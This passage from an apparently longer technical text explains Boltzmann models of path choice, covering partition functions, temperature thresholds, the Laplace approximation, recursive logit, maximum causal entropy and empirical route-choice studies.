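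The count also matters when measuring how close two points in a network are. Kivimäki and colleagues objected that the length of the shortest path doesn't reflect how many connections there are, and proposed a version of the soft minimum cost with a random walk as the default. Unlike the average cost of a noisy walker, this measure satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C never exceeds the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. In their tests of clustering and classification, it was among the best of the measures they compared.

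Leaving out high-cost paths to save time can also distort the probabilities if there are many such paths. Fisac and colleagues approximate Z by adding up only the lowest-cost plans, on the grounds that higher-cost ones contribute exponentially less. This worked well for their task, in which a robot chooses early moves that make the rest of its plan easy to guess. Across 270 layouts, the approximate and exact calculations picked the same plan in 242 cases when people saw one move, and in 263 when they saw two. But their online experiment had only five or six targets, so at most 120 orders remained after the first move. With the 1,001 paths above, keeping only the ten lowest-cost paths at T = 1 would put the best path's probability at 94%, when the true figure is 13%. Ramírez and Geffner's approximation has the same weakness because it also counts only the lowest-cost plans.

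### When longer paths take over

In a large network, the spread of paths can change abruptly with temperature. Koehler and Shin (2025), in *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem*, study the Boltzmann distribution over paths between two points in a random network of n points, where a path's cost is its number of links. Each point has a number of links roughly proportional to ln n. They find a threshold at T = 1/ln(ln n), in the units used here. They prove that below this threshold nearly all the probability lies on the shortest paths. They also report, without a detailed proof, that above it the distribution is close to uniform and typical paths are much longer than the shortest.

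The rule from the 1,000-path example explains why the change is so sharp. Koehler and Shin cite a result of Li and Schramm that, for small ε, about nᵋ paths are at most a fraction ε longer than the shortest. The shortest path has about ln n / ln(ln n) links, so these paths have up to ε ln n / ln(ln n) extra links. The logarithm of their number is ε ln n. Dividing the number of extra links by this logarithm gives 1/ln(ln n) for every ε, so slightly longer and much longer paths become competitive at the same temperature.

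A street grid has a similar threshold. If every junction offers three ways on, each extra block roughly triples the number of possible routes. If each block takes one minute to drive, this tripling offsets the penalty for the extra minute at T = 1/ln 3, or about 0.91 minutes. Above that temperature, if the commuter may drive in circles indefinitely, Z is infinite and the model gives no probabilities. A temperature of 1 minute, which caused no problem in the choice among three routes, is therefore too high for this grid.

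Modellers can keep Z finite by capping path length, as Koehler and Shin do, but above the threshold the cap largely determines the length of a typical path. Another remedy is a random-walk default, which divides a route's probability by three at each junction and so offsets the tripling in the number of routes.

### Paths through open space

Someone walking across a square can choose from a continuum of paths, so we can't count them. Instead we describe a path by d numbers, such as the walker's position at a series of moments, and look at how fast the cost rises as the path departs from the best one. At the best path the slope of the cost is zero, so to a first approximation the cost is quadratic:

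cost ≈ lowest cost + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ lists the departures from the best path in each of the d coordinates, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost, which measures how steeply the cost rises in each direction. Putting this quadratic approximation into the Boltzmann formula gives a weight proportional to exp(−δᵀHδ/2T), a Gaussian centred on the best path with covariance T·H⁻¹. Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. Deviations are larger in directions where the cost rises slowly, and their typical size grows with the square root of T, so quadrupling the temperature doubles the width of the spread.

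The approximation is popular in robotics because it needs little extra work. *Probabilistic Framework for Constrained Manipulations and Task and Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2020) obtains the Gaussian from a method that already searches for the best path using second derivatives. *Probabilistic Iterative LQR for Short Time Horizon MPC* (2020) does much the same with a standard solver, and states that the distribution is valid only near the best path.

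To find the mean excess cost, we choose coordinates in which H is diagonal. The excess is then a sum of d separate terms of the form ½hz², where z is a deviation with variance T/h. Each term averages T/2 whatever its steepness h, so

mean excess cost = dT/2

Only coordinates that the agent can vary freely count towards d. For example, in a robot with fewer motors than joints, some combinations of joint positions are impossible, so recording the extra joint positions does not increase d.

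Each term also has a variance of T²/2, so the excess has a standard deviation of T√(d/2). With 100 free coordinates and T = 1, the mean excess is 50 and the standard deviation is about 7. The agent therefore almost never takes a path whose cost is close to the minimum, even though the best path has the highest probability density. This is the continuous version of the 1,000-path example, since far more paths are slightly wrong in many coordinates than are right in all of them.

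Similar scaling appears when paths are discrete. *Towards a Lower Bound for the Average Case Runtime of Simulated Annealing* (2022) studies tours drawn from a Boltzmann distribution, where each tour visits n cities with random distances between them. At low temperatures, the expected cost is at least of order nT and its variance is at most of order nT². These bounds scale like dT/2 and dT²/2, with n in place of d.

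### How far a walker drifts

As an example, take a walker who crosses a square in n equal segments from one fixed point to another. The straight line is best, and a path's cost depends on its sideways steps:

cost = (k/2) · Σ(sideways step)²

The constant k says how strongly the walker dislikes swerving. If the end point were free, each sideways step would be an independent Gaussian with variance T/k, and after i steps the variance of the walker's sideways position would be iT/k. Counting backwards from the fixed end, it would be (n − i)T/k. The walker's position has to fit both ends, and when we multiply two Gaussians, the reciprocals of their variances add. The sideways variance at step i is therefore

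(T/k) · i(n − i)/n

For a path of n segments, the variance in position is zero at the ends and greatest midway, where it equals nT/(4k). With ten segments and T/k = 0.1 square metres, the standard deviation is 0.3 metres after the first step and 0.5 metres at the middle. An observer of many crossings should see a cigar-shaped bundle of paths.

Paths spread more widely at the middle than near the end, so being half a metre to one side is ordinary noise at the middle but strong evidence just before the end that the walker is heading somewhere else.

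### Two ways round an obstacle

If a pillar stands in the middle of the square, the walker can pass it on either side, but any path in between has a very high cost. The low-cost paths therefore form two separate groups, each with its own lowest-cost path, and no single Gaussian can represent both.

One option is to fit the Gaussian to the average of all the paths. Suppose the walker is equally likely to pass one metre to the left or one metre to the right of the pillar's centre, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres on each side. The probability of passing within half a metre of the centre is then 0.6%. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance peaks at the centre and puts 38% of its probability in that range. According to Honda, robots whose controllers average over paths in this way risk steering directly into the obstacle.

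The Laplace approximation avoids the pillar, but it keeps only the valley with the lowest-cost path. If the valleys are equally wide and the cost of passing on the left is just 0.1T lower, the Boltzmann distribution gives the left side 52% of the probability and the right side 48%. The Laplace approximation gives the left side 100%, and would give the right side 100% if its cost became slightly lower. An observer who used this approximation to infer goals would be too confident about where the walker was going next.

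*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) treats this restriction to one valley as an advantage. It expands the cost around the path the agent took, so it compares that path only with its neighbours. A walker who passes on the longer side can then count as a good planner if the path is efficient for that side. This assumes less of the agent than full planning does, but it ignores the evidence in the choice of side.

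A better approximation uses one Gaussian for each valley. The weight of a valley follows from the formula for Z that *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) derives by integrating the Gaussian:

Z ≈ exp(−lowest cost/T) · √((2πT)ᵈ / det H)

Narrow valleys receive less probability because det H is larger there. Suppose one route round the pillar passes through a tight gap, where H is four times as large in each of ten free coordinates as it is on the wider route. The square root of the determinant makes Z for the tight route smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The wider route is then more probable unless its cost is at least 6.9T higher. Width has the same effect as the number of paths had in the earlier example.

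There can be too many valleys to list. Ten pillars in a row, each with two ways round, produce up to 1,024 valleys, though many may be too costly to matter. Sampling whole paths, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do, can represent several ways round without listing them all.

Keeping both valleys also affects when an agent seems to commit to a path. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) ties temperature to the noise in an agent's motion. Honda explains the resulting behaviour with a robot approaching an obstacle. When the robot is far away, the two sides are almost equally probable and it does not commit to either. As it gets closer, chance disturbances favour one side and the other valley disappears. A planner that follows only the best path would pick a side at the start, and under the Laplace approximation the best steering does not depend on the noise.

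### One temperature for short and long paths

The mean excess cost of a path depends on its number of free positions as well as on T, so T alone does not measure how careful an agent is across different tasks. When the walker makes a crossing of ten segments, the path has nine free sideways positions and the mean excess cost is 4.5T. A crossing of 40 segments has 39 free positions, and the mean excess cost is 19.5T. With the same temperature and the same dislike of swerving, the walker's mean excess cost is over four times as high on the longer crossing, and the walker drifts a metre from the straight line at its middle instead of half a metre.

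Length alone doesn't determine the loss, however. If each of the commuter's three routes were ten hours longer, the mean loss at T = 1 would still be 0.36 minutes, which is 3.6% of a ten-minute trip but only 0.06% of a ten-hour one. The walker has more opportunities to deviate on the long crossing, while the commuter still makes one choice among three routes.

The modeller's choice of grid has a similar effect. Suppose we describe the ten-segment crossing with 100 shorter segments. Each sideways step becomes a tenth as large and there are ten times as many, so we must multiply k by ten to keep the cost of a given curve the same. The predicted drift at the middle is then still 0.5 metres, but the mean excess cost rises from 4.5T to 49.5T because the finer grid includes small wobbles that the coarser one could not represent.

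If a modeller sets the temperature by matching the average excess cost of real walkers, the finer grid will need a temperature 11 times lower and will then predict a drift of only 0.15 metres. Matching the observed drift would be safer, because the predicted drift does not depend on the grid once k is rescaled correctly. A modeller who forgot to rescale k would overestimate the drift, at 1.6 metres.

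The same arithmetic applies to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' simulated agents, whose β was 20. Their paths had 21 points in two dimensions. Fixing the start and end leaves 38 free coordinates, so near a lowest-cost path we would expect a mean excess cost of 38/(2 × 20), or 0.95 in their units. With 41 points it would be 1.95. Two studies that report the same β may therefore describe agents with quite different excess costs, even when they use the same cost function.

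### Letting the temperature vary

Transport researchers encountered the problem of trip length in surveys. Fosgerau and Bierlaire (2007), in *Circumventing the problem of the scale*, propose multiplying the cost by a random error instead of adding one, so that the effect of a time saving depends on the length of the journey. In the simplest version, a route's probability is proportional to cost^(−λ), so the odds between two routes depend on the ratio of their costs, not the difference. With λ = 10.5, the odds of a 10-minute route over an 11-minute one are 2.7 to 1, the same as under the Boltzmann model at T = 1. For trips of 600 and 601 minutes, the odds fall to 1.02 to 1, while the Boltzmann odds stay at 2.7 to 1.

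Fosgerau and Bierlaire compared the two forms on answers to survey questions about hypothetical trips. On Danish data for train, bus and car travel, the multiplicative form fitted much better. Even its simplest version, which ignored differences in taste between people, did better than an additive model that allowed for them. The Swiss results were mixed. For a set of rail choices, the additive form fitted slightly better until the model allowed for differences in taste. For choices among a train, a car and a planned high-speed line, the multiplicative form did better in 10 of 16 versions. The evidence against a constant temperature is good but not uniform. It may partly reflect the surveys, since Fosgerau and Bierlaire suggest that people judge the numbers on a questionnaire relative to each other.

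In *A closed-form bounded route choice model*, Cazor, Duncan and colleagues expect longer routes to have more variable errors because more of their features go unmeasured. Among the several remedies they review, one family of models uses a parameter q to set how fast the errors grow with cost, with q = 0 giving the ordinary logit model and q = 1 giving errors that grow in proportion to cost. Another approach ties the temperature to the distance between the start and the destination.

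Kivimäki and colleagues start from a walker that minimises average cost while keeping a fixed divergence from the default distribution. That divergence determines the temperature, but in practice they ask the user to supply β directly. If we held the divergence fixed instead, doubling every travel time would double T and leave the commuter's choices unchanged.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β vary along a path, so the model can describe a person who is careful in familiar situations and erratic in difficult ones. Lerner has tried this proposal on simulated agents in a small grid but has no results from people. With data from only one person, it is also impossible to distinguish a place where that person is careless from one where mistakes have little effect.

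Costs add up along a path, so exp(−cost/T) is a product with one factor for each segment. The multiplicative form is less suited to planning because a power of the total cost does not factor this way. Adding the same walk to every route would also change the odds, as it does with one-over-cost weights. Making the temperature depend on the distance of the whole trip avoids both problems, because T is then the same for every path between a given start and destination.

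## Computing path probabilities one step at a time

To find the probability of a path, we need Z, the sum of the weights of all allowed paths. With three routes we can add the weights by hand, but a street network has far too many routes to list. If every junction has three ways on, there are about 3.5 billion routes that are 20 junctions long. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) used data in which the average drive covered about 100 road segments. Even with two ways on after each segment, there would be about 10³⁰ routes of that length.

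The weight of a path is a product with one factor for each step, so we can compute Z one junction at a time. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, trace the idea to a traffic model that Dial published in 1971. Ziebart's group and a group of transport researchers later arrived independently at the same model of route choice, known in transport research as recursive logit.

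### Working backwards from the goal

Let Z(s) be the sum of the weights of all paths from state s to the goal. At the goal no cost remains, so Z(goal) = 1. From any other state, every path consists of one action followed by a path from the next state, and its weight is the factor for the first step times the weight of the rest. Adding up all the paths gives

Z(s) = Σ exp(−step cost/T) · Z(next state)

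with one term for each action available at s. The probability of an action is its term divided by the total:

P(action at s) = exp(−step cost/T) · Z(next state) / Z(s)

To check that these step-by-step choices give the right path probabilities, take a path that goes from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to the goal, with step costs c₁, c₂ and c₃. Its probability is the product of three action probabilities:

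[exp(−c₁/T)·Z(s₁)/Z(s₀)] · [exp(−c₂/T)·Z(s₂)/Z(s₁)] · [exp(−c₃/T)·Z(goal)/Z(s₂)]

Z(s₁) and Z(s₂) each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel, and Z(goal) is 1. This leaves exp(−(c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/T) / Z(s₀), the Boltzmann probability of the whole path. The same cancellation works for a path of any length.

Zimmermann and Frejinger run the calculation on a graph with four nodes, where node 4 is the goal and T = 1. Two direct links lead from node 1 to node 4, at costs of 2 and 6. A link from 1 to 2 costs 1. From node 2, the traveller can go straight to 4 at a cost of 2, or to node 3 at a cost of 1.5 and then on to 4 for another 1.5. Working backwards:

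- Z(4) = 1
- Z(3) = exp(−1.5) = 0.223
- Z(2) = exp(−2) + exp(−1.5) · 0.223 = 0.185
- Z(1) = exp(−2) + exp(−6) + exp(−1) · 0.185 = 0.206

At node 1, the traveller heads for node 2 with probability exp(−1) · 0.185/0.206, or 0.331. At node 2, the traveller takes the direct link with probability 0.731.

| Path | Cost | Product of step probabilities | exp(−cost)/Z(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4, short link | 2 | 0.657 | 0.657 |
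| 1–2–4 | 3 | 0.331 × 0.731 = 0.242 | 0.242 |
| 1–2–3–4 | 4 | 0.331 × 0.269 × 1 = 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 1–4, long link | 6 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

In a network without loops, the backward pass uses each link once, however many paths the links form. It also gives Z for every starting point with the same goal. A forward pass then gives the expected number of times the driver will use each street. We start with a probability of one at the origin, multiply by the action probabilities, and add up the probability that arrives at each street.

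The recursion closely resembles the standard method for finding shortest paths, in which the lowest cost from s is the minimum, over all actions, of the step cost plus the lowest cost from the next state. If we write C(s) for the soft minimum cost, −T ln Z(s), the recursion becomes

C(s) = −T ln Σ exp(−(step cost + C(next state))/T)

which replaces the minimum with a soft minimum. As T approaches zero, it turns into the shortest-path method.

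Because of the cancellation, a driver who picks a complete route before leaving and one who decides afresh at every junction can produce identical path probabilities. A model that matches those probabilities therefore may not describe how the driver chooses. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) lists the conditions for this equivalence: costs must add up along the path without discounting, each action must have a certain result, and the driver must reach the destination with probability one. The next section covers actions with random results, which need a different treatment.

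The state must also contain everything that affects later costs. If a left turn costs more than a right turn, the cost of entering a street depends on the street the driver came from, so Ziebart and colleagues use road segments as states instead of junctions. Similarly, if there is a deadline, whether a slow road is still allowed depends on the time already used. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (Tran, Mai and Hoang, 2025) enlarges the state to keep track of such limits. This excludes late routes, which the ordinary model would give small positive probabilities, but it multiplies the number of states.

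### Loops can make Z infinite

If we add a link of cost 1 from node 3 back to node 1, we can no longer work backwards one node at a time, because Z(1) depends on Z(2), Z(2) on Z(3), and Z(3) on Z(1). The equations are still linear in the Z values, so we can solve them together. One circuit of the loop costs 3.5 and has a weight of exp(−3.5), or 0.03. In Zimmermann and Frejinger's solution, the four paths without a loop have 97% of the probability, and paths with two or more circuits have less than 0.1%.

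Loops aren't always this harmless. Suppose a walker stands at a spot with m circular paths, each of which costs c and leads back to the same spot, and one exit that leads to the goal. The recursion is

Z = m · exp(−c/T) · Z + exp(−exit cost/T)

Writing r for m · exp(−c/T), the solution is Z = exp(−exit cost/T)/(1 − r). This is the sum of the series 1 + r + r² + … times the exit weight, and the series has a finite sum only if r is below 1, which means

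T < c / ln m

For two one-minute loops, the limit is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 minutes. With a single loop there is no limit, because ln 1 is zero. Above the limit, the number of paths grows faster than their weights shrink, as on the street grid in the previous section. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that Z can diverge even when every state has a negative reward.

A program may run without an error despite this problem. At T = 2, solving the equation directly gives a Z of −4.7 times the exit weight, which is meaningless because Z cannot be negative. Repeatedly updating Z from an initial guess makes it grow without bound.

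Even well below the limit, the model can also behave oddly. The walker takes another loop with probability r each time, so the average number of loops is r/(1 − r). This average is 0.4 at T = 0.5, 2.8 at T = 1 and 47 at T = 1.4. At a temperature of 1 minute, which seemed reasonable for the commuter's three routes, the walker spends an average of nearly three minutes on loops that bring no benefit.

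For a general network, we put the step weights between all non-goal states into a matrix. Barnes and colleagues prove that the calculation converges if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below one and diverges if it is above one. This eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the total weight of the paths changes with each added step. We can also check convergence quickly without eigenvalues, because Z is finite if the weights of the steps leaving each state add up to less than one. On the street grid, this requires 3 · exp(−1/T) < 1, which gives the same limit of 0.91 minutes as before.

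Networks without loops always have a finite solution, as *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) points out. Where there are loops, a modeller can restrict the set of paths, as *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (2022) does. This approach guarantees a solution in any network but may change the costs that the modeller infers from data.

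### A minimum level of rationality

Pitis describes another way the calculation can fail. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor multiplies the value of everything that follows an action. If the factor is always below one, the soft value equation has exactly one solution at every β. Pitis allows factors above one for actions that amplify future value, as an investment does.

The example has one state and two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of the future. The risky one gives −25 and doubles it. Always playing safe is worth 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Taking the risky action once and then playing safe is worth −25 + 2 × 20 = 15, so a perfect planner avoids it. But a Boltzmann agent gives every action some probability, and the soft value V must satisfy

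V = (1/β) · ln[exp(β(10 + 0.5V)) + exp(β(−25 + 2V))]

If V is large, the doubling makes the risky action look attractive, which raises V further. No finite V satisfies the equation when β is below (1/5)·ln(27/4), or about 0.382, which Pitis calls a minimum rationality threshold.

Pitis removes the threshold by requiring that the far future eventually stops mattering under every policy. The walker with the two loops doesn't meet this condition. No step discounts what follows it, so under a policy of circling forever, later minutes count as much as earlier ones. The walker also has a minimum β of ln 2 (about 0.69) per minute, which comes from the number of paths and doesn't require an amplifying action.

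### Weighting paths or weighting actions

The action-weighted model applies the exponential separately at each step:

P(action at s) ∝ exp(−(step cost + lowest cost from the next state)/T)

The path-weighted model has the same form as the action-weighted model, with the soft minimum cost in place of the lowest cost. An action-weighted agent may make a mistake now, but it judges each action as if it would make no mistakes afterwards. In the path-weighted model, an action's score also depends on how many low-cost paths follow it.

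Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three paths from A to B that have equal reward. Paths 1 and 2 share a road out of A and separate later, while path 3 leaves A on its own road. The path-weighted model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-weighted model gives each road out of A a probability of 50%, because the best path along either road has the same reward. Path 3 therefore gets 50%, and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each.

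This happens because action weighting compares paths only at the junction where they split. It compares path 3 with the better of paths 1 and 2, not with each separately. Researchers who label sequences of text call the same problem label bias. The probabilities therefore also depend on the direction of travel. If paths 1 and 2 stay apart until they reach B, all three paths split at B on the return trip, and the action-weighted model gives each a probability of one third.

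Action weighting can even make a higher-cost path the most probable one. Suppose paths 1 and 2 each cost 10, path 3 costs 10.5, and T is 1. Action weighting gives the three paths probabilities of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38, while path weighting gives them 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23.

This does not show which model describes people better. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small park they pass, many drivers would regard them as one route, and a 50% probability for path 3 would be reasonable. Action weighting also has the practical advantage that loops can't make the calculation diverge, because lowest costs are finite whenever a path to the goal exists. At T = 1, the action-weighted walker takes 0.74 loops on average, compared with 2.8 under path weighting.

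### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments. After discarding trips that were too short or too noisy or had too many loops, they fitted the models to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

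| Model | Distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Action-weighted, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-weighted, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Path-weighted | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path-weighted model did best on every measure, and the researchers report that its advantage was statistically significant. In matched distance, though, it gained only 1.5 percentage points over the action-weighted model's most probable path. The gain falls to about one point if we use the action-weighted model only to learn the costs and then predict the lowest-cost path. That method beats the fastest route by 5.4 points, so most of the path-weighted model's improvement over it came from learning what drivers care about besides time.

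A gap of 1.06 in log probability means that the path-weighted model made a typical observed route 2.9 times as probable, at about 1 in 940 compared with 1 in 2,700. (These figures are for the test trips according to the paper's table, but for the training trips according to its text.) Some of this gap may instead arise because the researchers, to save time and limit loops, fitted the path-weighted model over a fixed class of "reasonably good paths". Leaving paths out of Z raises the probability of those that remain.

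### Larger studies of route choice

Barnes and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 360,000 trips in nine metropolitan areas. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route. With a simple linear cost function, action weighting got 45.24% of car trips right and path weighting 45.21%. With their largest cost function, path weighting was slightly more accurate than action weighting for cars (50.07% against 49.88%) and slightly less accurate for two-wheelers (54.90% against 55.46%). Neither model had consistently better log probabilities.

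The small advantage in Pittsburgh therefore doesn't seem to be general, at least for predicting the single best route. The choice of cost function mattered far more. Predicting the fastest route was correct for 40.34% of car trips, about ten percentage points below the best models. However, the people were using the app's navigation, so their routes partly reflect what the app suggested.

The most accurate model combined the two, summing over all paths for the first ten steps and then assuming the lowest-cost path for the rest of the trip. It got 50.30% of car trips right and trained 70% faster than full path weighting. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan like this, considering many options nearby and simplifying farther away. A lead of 0.23 percentage points is weak evidence for a theory of planning, but it shows that leaving the variety of distant paths out of Z loses little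 accuracy.

Other researchers have moved away from the exponential model. *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) reports that methods learned from data often predict routes much more accurately than theory-based models. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that sequence models improve accuracy by using longer-range patterns in the observed routes. If so, a driver's next turn depends on more than the present road and the destination, and the usual definition of the state is incomplete.

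Predicting ordinary trips is also an easier test than predicting what drivers do when a bridge closes. We can compute a definite prediction for the closure by deleting the bridge and using the recursion to recompute Z, but Tran, Bui and Mai find little evidence on whether learned models predict such responses correctly.

### Adding up only the cheapest plans

The recursion needs a complete list of states. A robot arm with seven joints, each with 100 possible positions, has 10¹⁴ states, and if positions are continuous, no complete list exists. One alternative is the shortcut from the previous section, which adds up only the lowest-cost plans.

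Fisac and colleagues use branch and bound to find the lowest-cost orders for their robot's targets. The method repeatedly divides the possible orders into groups and calculates a lower limit on the cost of the orders in each group. If that limit is higher than the costs of all the plans it needs to keep, it discards the group without examining its members. In the few layouts where the approximate and exact calculations picked different plans, the approximate choice was on average 99% as predictable as the best one, and 89.5% in the worst case.

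A partial sum can make the plans we keep look far too probable, as the example of the 1,001 paths showed. Zimmermann and Frejinger give a network with 15 paths, whose costs range from 2.3 to 7.4 in units of T. The five lowest-cost paths have only 66% of the total weight, so a modeller who keeps only those overstates each of their probabilities by half. The eight lowest-cost paths have 88% of the weight, and the twelve lowest-cost have 99.7%.

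If we keep two plans, the odds between them stay correct, because both probabilities are too high by the same factor. But that factor differs between goals. If one goal has a single good path and another has many mediocre ones, the partial sum will be nearly right for the first and far too small for the second, which distorts a comparison of the two goals. The error can be worse when the modeller also uses the partial sum to learn costs. When Zimmermann and Frejinger fitted simulated trips using only the five or eight lowest-cost paths, plus the observed path if it was missing, the calculation failed to converge and its estimates implied that extra travel time was desirable.

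### Estimating Z from random samples

In continuous spaces, we can estimate Z by sampling paths instead. With a default distribution p₀ over paths, Z is the expected value of exp(−cost/T) under p₀, so we can draw many paths from p₀ and average their weights, exp(−cost/T). If another distribution q is easier to draw from, we can use importance sampling, which draws paths from q and multiplies each weight by p₀/q to correct for the difference.

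Honda explains how robots use sampling to choose their movements. In the most common method, the controller draws many sequences of control inputs from a Gaussian centred on its previous plan. It simulates each sequence, calculates a weight from the sequence's cost, and divides that weight by the sum of all the weights. The new plan is the weighted average of the sequences. The robot carries out the plan's first input, then repeats the process. The method needs simulated costs but not their derivatives, so it works even where a collision makes the cost jump, and the simulations can run in parallel. The Gaussian is also the default distribution, so moving its centre changes the target distribution as well as where the controller searches.

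The main source of error is that a few samples may carry nearly all the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of samples if all the weights are equal and is close to one if a single sample dominates.

Suppose the Boltzmann distribution is Gaussian and we draw samples from a Gaussian with the same centre but twice the width, as we would if we used samples suited to a temperature four times too high. In one dimension, 1,000 of these samples are about as useful as 660 drawn from the Boltzmann distribution itself. Each additional free coordinate reduces their usefulness by the same factor. In ten coordinates, 1,000 samples are about as useful as 16, and in 20 it takes about 3,900 to match one.

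Low temperatures therefore make sampling harder, although they make the agent's behaviour more predictable. Honda notes that no general method can calculate in advance how many samples a problem needs. The available theoretical bounds omit the effect of temperature and tend to overestimate how many are needed. In practice, a controller can monitor the effective sample size and draw more samples when it falls.

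Importance sampling gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average, but many estimates can be too low and a few far too high. The soft minimum cost calculated from such an estimate is therefore too high on average. The most serious error occurs when the samples miss a whole group of good paths. If only one sample in 1,000 passes an obstacle on its lower-cost side, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 samples will. The controller then behaves as if that side did not exist. The effective sample size can still be high, because it depends only on the samples drawn, and their weights may be nearly equal.

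## When costs depend on chance or on other planners

In the examples so far, an agent that chose a path always got that path at its stated cost. On real trips, an accident may block a road, or a route may become slow because too many drivers pick it. The agent then controls its actions but not their results, and a formula that assigns probabilities to whole paths can get those probabilities badly wrong.

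### A safe route and a gamble

Suppose a driver can take back streets, which cost 4, or an expressway, which costs 0 if clear and 10 if jammed. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the driver finds out which one holds only after getting on. The expressway costs 5 on average, so a perfect planner who minimizes average cost takes the back streets.

A natural way to include chance is to multiply each path's weight by the probability of its outcomes:

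P(path) ∝ P(outcomes) · exp(−cost/T)

At T = 1, the back streets have a weight of exp(−4), or 0.0183. The clear expressway has a weight of 0.5, and the jammed one has a weight of 0.5 · exp(−10), or 0.00002. The driver therefore takes the expressway with probability 96%. If we average the expressway's cost before applying the exponential, its weight is exp(−5), or 0.0067, and the probability falls to 27%.

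The formula gives 96% because it treats good luck as something the driver can choose. It implies that only one expressway trip in 22,000 meets a jam, when the true chance is one in two, so no driver could produce that distribution. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describe such an agent as "paying" a penalty to ignore the world's randomness. The penalty is T times the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability. Here it is ln 2, so the driver acts as if accepting an extra cost of 0.69 would guarantee a clear road.

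Lowering the temperature makes this worse. Suppose the expressway is clear only 1% of the time, so that its average cost is 9.9. Path weighting still gives it a probability of 35% at T = 1 and 97% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the formula ranks actions by their best possible outcomes, however improbable. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, calls this behaviour risk-seeking and considers the formula unsuitable in many cases where outcomes are random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the optimism as an artifact of the calculation.

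Path weighting would also be a poor model of the people who are optimistic about traffic, because it uses one number for both their optimism and their carelessness, and makes the most careful drivers the most optimistic.

### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey repair the model by changing the entropy that the observer maximises. Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the uncertainty in the agent's choices and the uncertainty in how the world responds. If the observer maximises this sum, the model rewards the agent for seeking out randomness. Even if we hold the chance of a jam at one half, the expressway gets a bonus of T ln 2 because its outcome is unpredictable, which lowers its effective cost from 5 to 4.31 and raises its probability from 27% to 42%.

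Causal entropy leaves out the world's part. It adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts:

causal entropy = Σ H(action at step t | states up to t, earlier actions)

H is the entropy of the action given that information. The observer maximises this sum while matching the known averages, as in Jaynes's derivation, and takes the probabilities of chance events as given. The solution is a set of equations called the soft Bellman equations. In terms of cost, they are

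Q(s, a) = step cost + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · C(s′)

C(s) = −T ln Σ exp(−Q(s, a)/T)

P(a | s) = exp(−(Q(s, a) − C(s))/T)

The first sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the second over the available actions a. Q(s, a) is the cost of an action plus the average cost from the next state onward, and C(s) is the soft minimum of Q(s, a) over actions. C is zero at the goal, and we work backwards from there, as in the previous section. Replacing the soft minimum with an ordinary minimum gives the standard method for optimal planning under chance. The two minimums are close when the temperature is low, so a low temperature again means careful planning.

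Path weighting differs only in the first equation, where it uses

Q(s, a) = step cost − T ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−C(s′)/T)

This is never higher than the average, and it is lower whenever the possible next states differ in C. For small differences, the gap is about the variance of C divided by 2T.

The causal model still accounts for the driver's ability to react to events after seeing them. Suppose a driver who meets a jam can leave at an exit and finish the trip at a total cost of 6. At T = 1, the soft minimum cost of being in the jam is then 5.98, and the expressway's Q is half of that. The probability of choosing the expressway rises from 27% to 73%.

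Averaging assumes that the driver is indifferent to risk. For a driver who hates being late, the modeller has to make the cost of a delay grow faster than its length. The probabilities in the first equation should also be the ones the driver believes. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimated such beliefs from the actions of 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's true physics did.

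### When the two models agree

If each action has only one possible result, the average over next states has a single term and both versions of Q reduce to the step cost plus C(s′). The causal model is then identical to the 2008 path model, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. The Pittsburgh taxi results are unaffected, because Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network as deterministic.

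Their 2008 paper proposed a treatment of chance in which the result of every possible action is settled in advance. The world is deterministic for each set of results, so the ordinary formula applies. Each set has its own Z, and we can average over the sets. Because this average is usually too hard to compute, they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every set. These assumptions lead to the formula that gave 96%. In the expressway example, Z is 1.02 when the road is clear and 0.018 when it is jammed, a ratio of 55, so the approximation fails.

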